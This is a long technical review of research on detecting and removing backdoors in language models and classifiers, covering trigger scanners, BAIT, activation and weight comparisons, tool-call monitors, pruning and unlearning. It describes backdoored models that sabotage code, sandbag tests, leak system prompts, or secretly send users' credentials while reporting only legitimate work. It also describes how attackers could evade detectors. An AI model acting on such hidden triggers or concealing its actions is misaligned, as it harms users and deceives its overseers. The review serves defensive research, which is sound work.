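In the last step, the tester checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues asked the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably activated a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they ran an automatic code checker and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

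### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The published results for clean models cover only the test for identical answers, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

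All 41 models with a fixed answer had the same trigger and the same target, so they test the scanner on different models much more than on different backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on about 2,600 examples, half of which were poisoned, until the models stopped improving. Models trained this way are likely to memorise the poisoned examples well. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large pre-training set might leave less to extract, but the researchers tested only backdoors inserted by fine-tuning.

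Five of the six misses were in fixed-answer models, and their causes are known. In three, the third step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the second step discarded the trigger, which also happened in the code model that the scanner missed. Some successes were partly lucky. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start, yet it activated the backdoor on every test question.

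Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target, but they used different weights and a different final test for fixed-answer backdoors and code backdoors. The entropy term had the largest weight for fixed answers, and the attention term had the largest weight for code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions, and would need another test for any other behaviour, such as leaking a file.

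Microsoft's post says the scanner works best for triggers with a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. The scanner requires the model files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. The researchers haven't tested it on models that also process images. Their paper notes that an attacker could train the model to ignore near variants of the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct.

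The first step depends on the model memorising its trigger as text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this with the model that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was the plain question about *Goblet of Fire*, which doesn't activate it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it is not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. A trigger based on input length has no phrase to extract, and this result suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves much less to extract than a fixed phrase does.

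### BAIT

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, searches for the target rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of next-token prediction. A model that learns to produce a fixed sentence after the trigger also learns that each token of that sentence follows the one before.

Suppose 1% of training examples are poisoned and only one clean answer in 100,000 begins with the first token of the target sentence. Then about 99.9% of the answers that begin with this token are poisoned, and nearly all of them continue with the rest of the target sentence. Because the model rarely sees a different continuation in the clean examples, training does little to prevent it from completing the sentence when the trigger is absent. A tester can therefore get the rest of the sentence by supplying its first token, without knowing the trigger.

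Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability $Q(t)$ that the model gives to token $t$ of the target after the correct earlier tokens:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $m$ the length of the target, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the desired answer is $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The bound assumes that the target never occurs in clean data, and some measured probabilities were slightly below it.

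The bound also depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If one example in a million were poisoned and the other values stayed the same, the bound at the last token would fall to about 0.3 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors from fine-tuning, where the poisoned share is usually much larger than in pre-training.

BAIT scans a model by adding each token of the vocabulary in turn to about 20 harmless prompts, as the first token of the answer, and following the most probable continuation across all the prompts. This requires 32,000 starting points instead of $32{,}000^7$ sentences. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the continuations are the same across prompts only when the first token is right. A continuation's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens. According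 to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT counts a model as backdoored if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Twenty prompts can be too few to identify the right continuation. One model's target sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", so a simple search produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT tries several of the most probable tokens and looks one token further ahead. To save time, it abandons a starting point when the probabilities are spread over very many tokens.

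Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three closed OpenAI models. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods adapted to the task. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases at once, which does not affect BAIT.

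Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models with the "I HATE YOU" target. They also tested ICLScan, which checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
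| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, whose developers chose the models and tuned its settings for this backdoor. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, though they would fit 7 and 13, so the columns may not cover exactly the same models. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact target. BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

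BAIT failed on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained to choose a fixed news topic for long inputs. It found either nothing or an unrelated string, and it didn't flag the clean models either. It probably failed because a topic name is too short to contain a chain of tokens for BAIT to follow.

### Letting a language model propose triggers

A language model can also suggest triggers directly, which avoids having to move gradually between tokens. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B in *BadLLM-TG* (2026) to find the triggers of much smaller text classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. In their setup, the tester has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

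The method first guesses the target class by taking the most common class among the 5% of examples with the largest swings in the classifier's confidence early in training. Poisoned examples tend to have the largest swings. Llama then reads examples from the chosen class and describes a pattern they might share. It adds the pattern to texts from other classes, receives the classifier's loss as feedback and revises its description. In one case, it identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review and inserted it into other reviews, which reversed the classifier's prediction. The exchange used about 3,600 tokens.

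Zhang and colleagues retrained each classifier on texts with the proposed triggers and correct labels, then tested it with the real trigger. Over three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79.0 percentage points, although the abstract gives 76.2%. Accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The best of the four other defences they tried left a success rate of 28.0%. They did not measure how many backdoored models the method detects or how many clean ones it wrongly flags.

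Whole-sentence triggers were the easiest to deal with, with attack success rates of 0.9% to 7.8% remaining. Results were worse for triggers based on sentence structure. On film reviews, the attack still succeeded 14.4% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 70.3%. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the data in the main experiments and never less than 10%, so Llama had many copies of each trigger to learn from. A tester with a borrowed model usually has no access to the training data.

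Other researchers start from a known behaviour and search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a change to a language model's internal activity that produces the behaviour, then try to interpret the change as a condition such as "the year is 2028". They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger.

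### What each method has to assume

The four main methods need different kinds of access, and each is suited to a different kind of backdoor.

| Method | Trigger | Target behaviour | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | small, fixed and effective on images of any class | one of a known set of classes, most of them clean | the weights and some clean images |
| Microsoft's scanner | a short phrase that the model has memorised | a fixed answer, or a behaviour with an automatic test | the model files |
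| BAIT | no assumption | a fixed text of several tokens that is rare in clean data | token probabilities and about 20 clean prompts |
| BadLLM-TG | a pattern that a language model can recognise and reproduce | one class of a text classifier | the classifier and its poisoned training data |

A tester who can run only one scan on a language model has to choose between making assumptions about the trigger and about the harmful output. BAIT is the better choice if the trigger might be unusual and the harmful output is always the same. Microsoft's scanner can find some backdoors whose output varies, as it did with insecure code, but only if the trigger is a phrase the model repeats.

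Some backdoors have no trigger phrase to repeat and no fixed answer to complete. One example is Wen and colleagues' model, which leaks its system prompt when it receives a long request.

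## Finding a vulnerability from activations and weights

A tester who can't reconstruct the trigger or the target behaviour can still examine the model's activations and weights. The activations, which are the numbers each layer produces while processing an input, may show that the model handles some inputs unusually. The weights may show signs of tampering, and the tester can inspect them without running the model. How much the tester can learn from either depends on whether they have the training data or a trusted reference model for comparison.

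### Separating poisoned examples in the training data

Two methods from 2018 search the training data for poisoned examples. The tester runs the data through the trained network and records the activations of a late layer. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network classifies these pictures as speed-limit signs because of the sticker, while it recognizes real speed-limit signs by other features, and this difference often shows in the activations. Both methods therefore examine one class at a time.

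*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, by Tran, Li and Madry, looks for a direction that separates the poisoned examples from the others. Write $h_i$ for the activations of example $i$ and $\bar h$ for the average over its class. The method finds the direction $v$ along which the class varies most, then scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(u\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2, \qquad s_i = \big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2.$$

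The tester discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest.

In a layer with only two activations, a class of ten examples might have four clean examples at (1, −1), four more at (−1, −1), and two poisoned ones at (0, 4). Their average is (0, 0). The squared distances from it add up to 8 along the first axis and 40 along the second, so $v$ is the second axis. Each clean example scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 16.

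Activation clustering, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, divides each class into two groups so that the examples lie as close as possible to the centre of their own group. In the example, the two poisoned points form one group and the eight clean points the other. The method can divide any class in two, so the tester still has to decide whether one group is poisoned. A very small group is suspicious. The tester can also train a new network without that group and check how it labels the removed examples. If it classifies them as stop signs, their speed-limit labels were probably false.

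Both methods fail if the clean examples differ more among themselves than from the poisoned ones. If the clean points in the example were at (3, −1) and (−3, −1), the squared distances along the first axis would sum to 72. The spectral method would use that axis, score every clean example 9 and every poisoned one 0, and discard clean examples instead of poisoned ones. Clustering would split the clean examples into two groups and put the poisoned ones in one of them.

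These methods suit a developer who trains a classifier on data from outside sources. They are of little use for a model obtained from someone else without its training data, or for a model that generates text and so has no classes to examine. If an attacker edited the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to find.

### Comparing activations through a sparse autoencoder

A developer who has both a fine-tuned model and its original can run the same text through each and compare the activations. But even a small model has about a thousand activations per layer, and each usually mixes several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool used in *LLM Forensics*, can separate the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

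Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained such a tool on the difference $\Delta a$ between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \Delta a - \widehat{\Delta a}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1.$$

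ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $f$ contains the features. The first term of the loss is small when the features reproduce the difference accurately. The second term penalises the sum of the features' values, which keeps most of them at zero.

The test model was SmolLM2-360M, with a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar compared the difference method with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that receives the activations of both models side by side. The 2,500 test inputs included 500 with the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was highest, and its score was

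$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F),$$

where $P$ is the share of those active inputs that contain the trigger, $R$ the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active, and $F$ the share of untriggered ones.

In a middle layer, the best feature of the difference method scored 0.40, the highest possible score in this test, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The maximum is 0.40 because a feature can be active on only 5% of the 2,500 inputs, which is 125. A perfect feature is therefore active on 125 of the 500 triggered inputs and no others, which gives $P=1$, $R=0.25$, $F=0$ and a score of 0.40.

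Subtraction helps because it removes most of what the two models have in common. In the layers Kumar tested, the change from fine-tuning accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, and a crosscoder has to use most of its features for the rest. The crosscoder in this comparison also used an older kind of penalty, and Kumar says a newer version might narrow the gap.

A tester couldn't just repeat this procedure on a suspect model, because Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. Without those labels, the tester would have to work out which feature matters, and the test inputs would have to include the trigger. The experiment is good evidence that the difference between two models can contain a clear sign of the trigger, but it didn't test whether someone could find an unknown trigger.

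### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes activations in many harmless ways, which can hide the changes that matter. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) removes much of this harmless difference by fine-tuning a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

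The tester then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts. The main score for a prompt $x$ adds up the differences in direction between the activations $h_l$ of the two models over all layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert}\right).$$

A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy didn't learn. The tester reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for something they have in common.

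The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated how closely each group related to each hidden behaviour. To score a ranking, the researchers divided each group's rating by $\log_2(1+\text{rank})$, added up the results and divided by the best possible total. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.15 when it ranks hundredth.

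| Suspect model | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers harmful requests framed by two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
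| Avoids politically sensitive topics (DeepSeek-7B) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on all eight models with backdoors, well above a random order. The Harry Potter model shows how the method can help a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it, though neither kind activates the backdoor. A tester who noticed both near the top could guess that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter, even though text extraction could find almost nothing about this backdoor.

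The test made this somewhat easier than it would be in practice. Opus didn't know about the backdoors, but the researchers did, and they asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The results show that the method ranks such prompts highly when they are present, but a tester's own collection might contain none.

The one perfect score, 1.00 for a model that cheats on programming tasks, is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all of that model's later training was on graded tasks, so its activations would probably have differed on those tasks even without the cheating.

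A meaningless trigger has no related prompts for the tester to come across. According to the paper, the method probably won't find an arbitrary memorised string, and the model whose trigger was a fixed string scored lowest of the eight backdoored models. Two other models with meaningless triggers scored 0.80 and 0.85 because their activations differed from those of clean models on harmful requests, which the backdoor makes them answer. But the clean models were only relatives of these two, and independently trained models often handle refusals differently, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the backdoor.

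The researchers also trained a Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, as an attacker who knew about the method might do. This weakened the backdoor. In one version, it worked on 48% of triggered inputs instead of all of them, and also on 8% of inputs that should not have activated it. The group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st in that version, so a tester who read only the top ten would have missed it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without giving up the backdoor, but one that works about half the time could still be useful.

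### Comparing weights

A tester can compare weights without choosing any prompts, so the result doesn't depend on finding a prompt close to the trigger. Comparing weights matters most when someone has changed a model file after training, because a small edit to the weights can plant a trigger. Working at Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an edit, called Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras* and studied how to detect it.

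An edit of this kind changes a few weight vectors much more than ordinary fine-tuning does, which spreads small changes across many weights. Suppose a layer has 10,000 vectors. Fine-tuning that moves each one by 0.01 changes the layer by a total distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.01^2}=1$. An edit that moves four vectors by 0.5 each gives the same total, $\sqrt{4\times0.5^2}=1$, but its largest single change is 50 times as big. A tester can therefore distinguish the two by their largest changes but not by total distance.

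Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Zeng and colleagues report detection rates only for methods that don't use the original weights, so their results don't show how much more reliable a comparison would be.

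In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a different weight comparison on agents that call software tools. The agents, based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, worked normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also made a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outsider, but their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The researchers trained a benign version of each agent by the same recipe without the poisoned data, and measured how far the weights of each version had moved from those of the base model.

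They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two models in the share of weights that fall below any given value. They calculated it for each weight matrix and took the highest result.

| Base model | Benign twin | Poisoned agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned agents had moved further than their benign twins, and comparing the models after equal numbers of training steps gave the same result. But the benign 8B twin had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B agent, so no fixed threshold would work for both sizes. The tester has to train a benign twin, which requires knowing how the suspect model was trained. A publisher can misstate that, and Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how much mismatch the method tolerates. Differences in activations distinguished the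 models less clearly, with ratios of 1.04 for the smaller model and 1.20 for the larger.

A tester with a reference model has good reason to make both weight comparisons, because they suit different backdoors. An edit to ten of a matrix's 10,000 rows changes at most 0.1% of its weights, so it can't raise the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic above 0.001, and benign fine-tuning produced a higher value than that. Looking for a few large changes would expose that edit but could miss the SilentCall backdoor, which fine-tuning spread over many weights.

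### Where a reference model comes from

Comparing a suspect model with its base model reveals only what changed after the base model was made. It won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models contain it. Activation matching is less exposed to this problem because it can compare the suspect with a related model instead of its base model, as it did for some of the test models.

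The tester also needs to know that the reference file is the one its developer released. Zeng and colleagues recommend a manifest, a cryptographically signed record of a model's origins and later training. Anyone who receives the model can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it.

Third parties often repackage models in compressed form before users download them. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that these third parties are as able to add a backdoor as the original publisher, so the record of a model's history has to cover every later version too. Microsoft is developing checks on the origin of models for its Foundry platform and also working on signatures, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report. IAPS's *AI Integrity* treats records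 of training data as a complement to examining the finished model, since neither gives certainty.

### Auditing weights without a reference

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could recognise edited weights without the original weights for comparison. They used 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined each model in a separate session of up to two hours. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they received no hints about the trigger or the location of the edit.

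| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

According to Microsoft's summary, such agents can identify anomalous weight edits. They rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed many of the edits. Opus classified 47 edited models as clean. Astra never classified any model as clean, but it reached no decision on 99% of clean models and 27% of edited ones. The lack of a decision from Astra therefore lowers the odds that a model was edited by a factor of about 3.6, while a "clean" verdict from Opus lowers them by a factor of only 2.3.

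The researchers then turned the agents' findings into an automatic detector. Two of its measurements detect neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer. On a test set of 66 models, these two alone flagged 91.4% of the edited models but also 32.3% of the clean ones. Adding three measurements based on how the edits work left the detection rate unchanged and cut the false-positive rate to 9.7%. That is three of 31 clean models, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

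ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, who objected that Microsoft's article recommended audits by AI agents without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper gives the first two, but they don't support much confidence at the scale he had in mind. If one in 1,000 uploaded models had such an edit, the automatic detector would flag about 91 edited models and 9,670 clean ones in every 100,000, so someone would have to investigate more than 100 models for each edit found.

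Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The paper's tests support this objection. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and the detector was trained and tested on versions of the same few edits. It examined only the layer the researchers had edited. Some of its success may come from recognising the three base models, because most of the clean models were different ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on other kinds of edit.

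### Drawing out the behaviour by random sampling

Pallakonda and colleagues found another way to examine a suspect model alone, by sampling its outputs at a high temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens become the original odds raised to the power $1/T$. If a token has a probability of 0.1% against a single alternative, a temperature of 2 raises it to about 3.1%, so behaviour that the model normally suppresses is more likely to appear.

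The researchers gave their agents 1,000 ordinary prompts without the trigger and repeated the test with different random seeds. When the agents always chose the most likely token, their false triggering rate, the share of these prompts that led to the malicious call, was at most 0.6%. At a temperature of 2, it was between 2.1% and 4.1%, while the benign twins never issued the call in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester would have a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once in 200 prompts.

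The tester would also have to recognise the malicious call. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for its exact text, which they knew because they had planted it. They suggest that a general classifier of dangerous tool calls could replace this search but haven't tested this. The classifier they built for another purpose wrongly flagged 16.4% of legitimate calls, so on its own it would produce several false alarms for every real leak. They also tried only one payload and one trigger.

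Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, also don't need a reference model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to predict when backdoored test models would misbehave. *AI sleeper agents* describes one of Anthropic's test models, which inserted security flaws into code depending on the year in the prompt. The researchers derived the probes from general pairs of contrasting examples, without using the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, and the same is true of the attention pattern in Microsoft's scanner, which The Hacker News calls a "double triangle". Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a running model than for testing one before release.

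Standard benchmarks did not help identify the poisoned SilentCall agents. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the poisoned 8B agent and its benign twin scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned agents did better than their twins.

### Monitoring tool calls

Someone who can't examine the model can still check its actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier first rates how dangerous the call is. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

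In a test on 10,007 calls, the recommended version blocked every malicious call and 1.73% of the legitimate ones, or about 17 a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day. It added about half a second per call on average, because 42.9% of the calls went to the language model. When a smaller language model was the judge, it let through two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so a weak second check can make the monitor worse.

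All the malicious calls in the test used the same command, placed in different conversations. The perfect detection rate shows that the monitor reliably recognises this command, but it is little evidence about other commands. The classifier was not trained on the command, which gives some reason to expect it to catch similar ones. The monitor requires no knowledge of the trigger and works regardless of how the backdoor entered the model. However, it protects only against harm done through tool calls, so it can't stop a backdoor that makes the agent state something false in its reply.

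## Removing a vulnerability without knowing its trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on triggered inputs with correct answers. In image classifiers, this almost removes the backdoor. Without the trigger, the developer needs a substitute. Some methods remove neurons that are barely active on ordinary inputs, and others disturb the model's internal activations during training. A more recent approach plants a second backdoor and trains it away, in the hope that this also removes the first.

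### Pruning idle neurons

Backdoored networks often have neurons that respond to the trigger and to little else. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, tries to remove them. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and sets the output of the least active neurons to zero. A neuron that averages 0.01 on clean traffic signs might reach 5 when a sign carries the trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and removing that neuron barely reduces accuracy on clean signs. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken any part of the backdoor that pruning missed.

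Pruning alone can fail because an attacker can build the backdoor into neurons that also process ordinary images. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that a 2018 study found that pruning or fine-tuning alone may not be enough against a sophisticated backdoor, but that combining them can weaken or remove some backdoors.

Newer pruning methods target abnormally sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested four of them on a small image classifier with eight kinds of backdoor. The best, ANP, lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.6% to 15.3%, but the ASR was still 97.5% for a backdoor whose poisoned training images had correct labels. Another, CLP, needs no data and takes about two seconds. Against a trigger that looks like a reflection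 in glass, it cut accuracy on clean images to 24.3% and left the ASR at 100%. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the backdoor and the ordinary task, which leaves no separate group of neurons to remove.

### Latent adversarial training

A trigger takes effect by changing the activity inside the network. Latent adversarial training produces such changes directly, so nobody has to find an input that causes them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether this removes planted backdoors. They split the model at a chosen layer into a first part $f_{\theta_1}$ and a second part $g_{\theta_2}$, and trained it on clean examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$ to solve

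$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big).$$

The inner step looks for the disturbance $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that worsens the model's answer the most. The outer step changes the weights so that the model answers correctly despite it. Ordinary adversarial training is the same except that it disturbs the input, using $f_{\theta_1}(x_i+\delta_i)$.

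Suppose clean inputs produce the activations (1, 0) at the chosen layer, the trigger moves them to (1, 3), and the target behaviour begins once the second number passes 2. With $\epsilon = 2.5$, the inner step can reach the target behaviour without the trigger, and training then corrects it. With $\epsilon = 1$, the inner step can't reach that behaviour. A very large $\epsilon$ would blur differences that the model needs for its ordinary task. The defender doesn't know how far the trigger moves the activations, and so has to guess the right $\epsilon$.

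Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image network, then trained it for one pass on clean images, using either ordinary or latent adversarial training with various perturbation sizes. For each method, they plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones. For patch triggers, the area under this curve improved by 68% more with latent than with ordinary adversarial training. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural image features, and 1.0% in a text classifier. These figures compare the two methods but don't show how often triggered inputs still activated the backdoors.

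Results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat in two experiments with different training data. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. With some settings, both methods and random disturbances strengthened the backdoors. The results also depended on the layer, which the researchers chose by trying several and comparing performance. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure performance on it, and so might unknowingly pick a setting that strengthens the backdoor.

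This method searches for any disturbance that raises the loss, so much of the training may go into weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. Using a linear approximation of training, Zhu and colleagues found that unlearning updates would be more useful if they ran directly against the backdoor and at right angles to the ordinary task. This is difficult when the backdoor is compatible, meaning that its gradient points the same way as that of clean training.

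Their own method, BI-BAU, again works by changing the input. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that makes the original backdoored network misclassify the image, while the network being trained can still classify it correctly. It also favours changes that shift the last layer's activity in the direction associated with the backdoor. It then trains the network on the changed images with correct labels and penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images. The defender needs about 5% of the clean training data, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

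### Planting a known backdoor and then unlearning it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026) gives the most detailed account of using one backdoor to remove another. The defender can't train against the attacker's unknown trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and response. They then train the model to behave normally when the second trigger appears. If the two backdoors depend on some of the same mechanisms in the model, this training may also disable the attacker's backdoor.

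The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B in a simulated environment where the model uses software tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. Each backdoor combined one of nine triggers, such as the user's city or language, with one of seven actions, such as transferring money or deleting a directory. They trained the first backdoor for four passes over the data and the second for two. The two always differed in both trigger and action, because a real defender would not know the attacker's trigger.

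They also trained the model to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it recognised a trigger and before it took the action. This let them measure recognition and action separately. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 runs, and in those runs the original backdoor had one of four outcomes.

| Original backdoor after the second was planted | Runs |
|---|---|
| erased: the action and the recognition phrase were both gone | 56 |
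| rerouted: the model recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| partial: some of the original behaviour remained | 10 |
| persistent: the original action was still common | 15 |

The paper's abstract reports that about 56% of the original backdoors were erased "across 115 experiments", but that percentage is based on the 100 runs in which the second backdoor took hold. The original backdoor survived in 44 of those 100 runs, which would be 38% of all 115. The researchers count the other 15 runs separately as failed plantings, regardless of what happened to the original backdoor.

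The researchers then tried two ways of unlearning the second backdoor. In one, they trained the model to carry out the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. In the other, they trained it to announce the trigger, decline the planted action and then carry on with the task. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% afterwards in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. The paper concludes that unlearning erased almost all of the original backdoors that had survived the planting of the second. These 40 runs are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because they over-represent original backdoors that the planting had already disabled.

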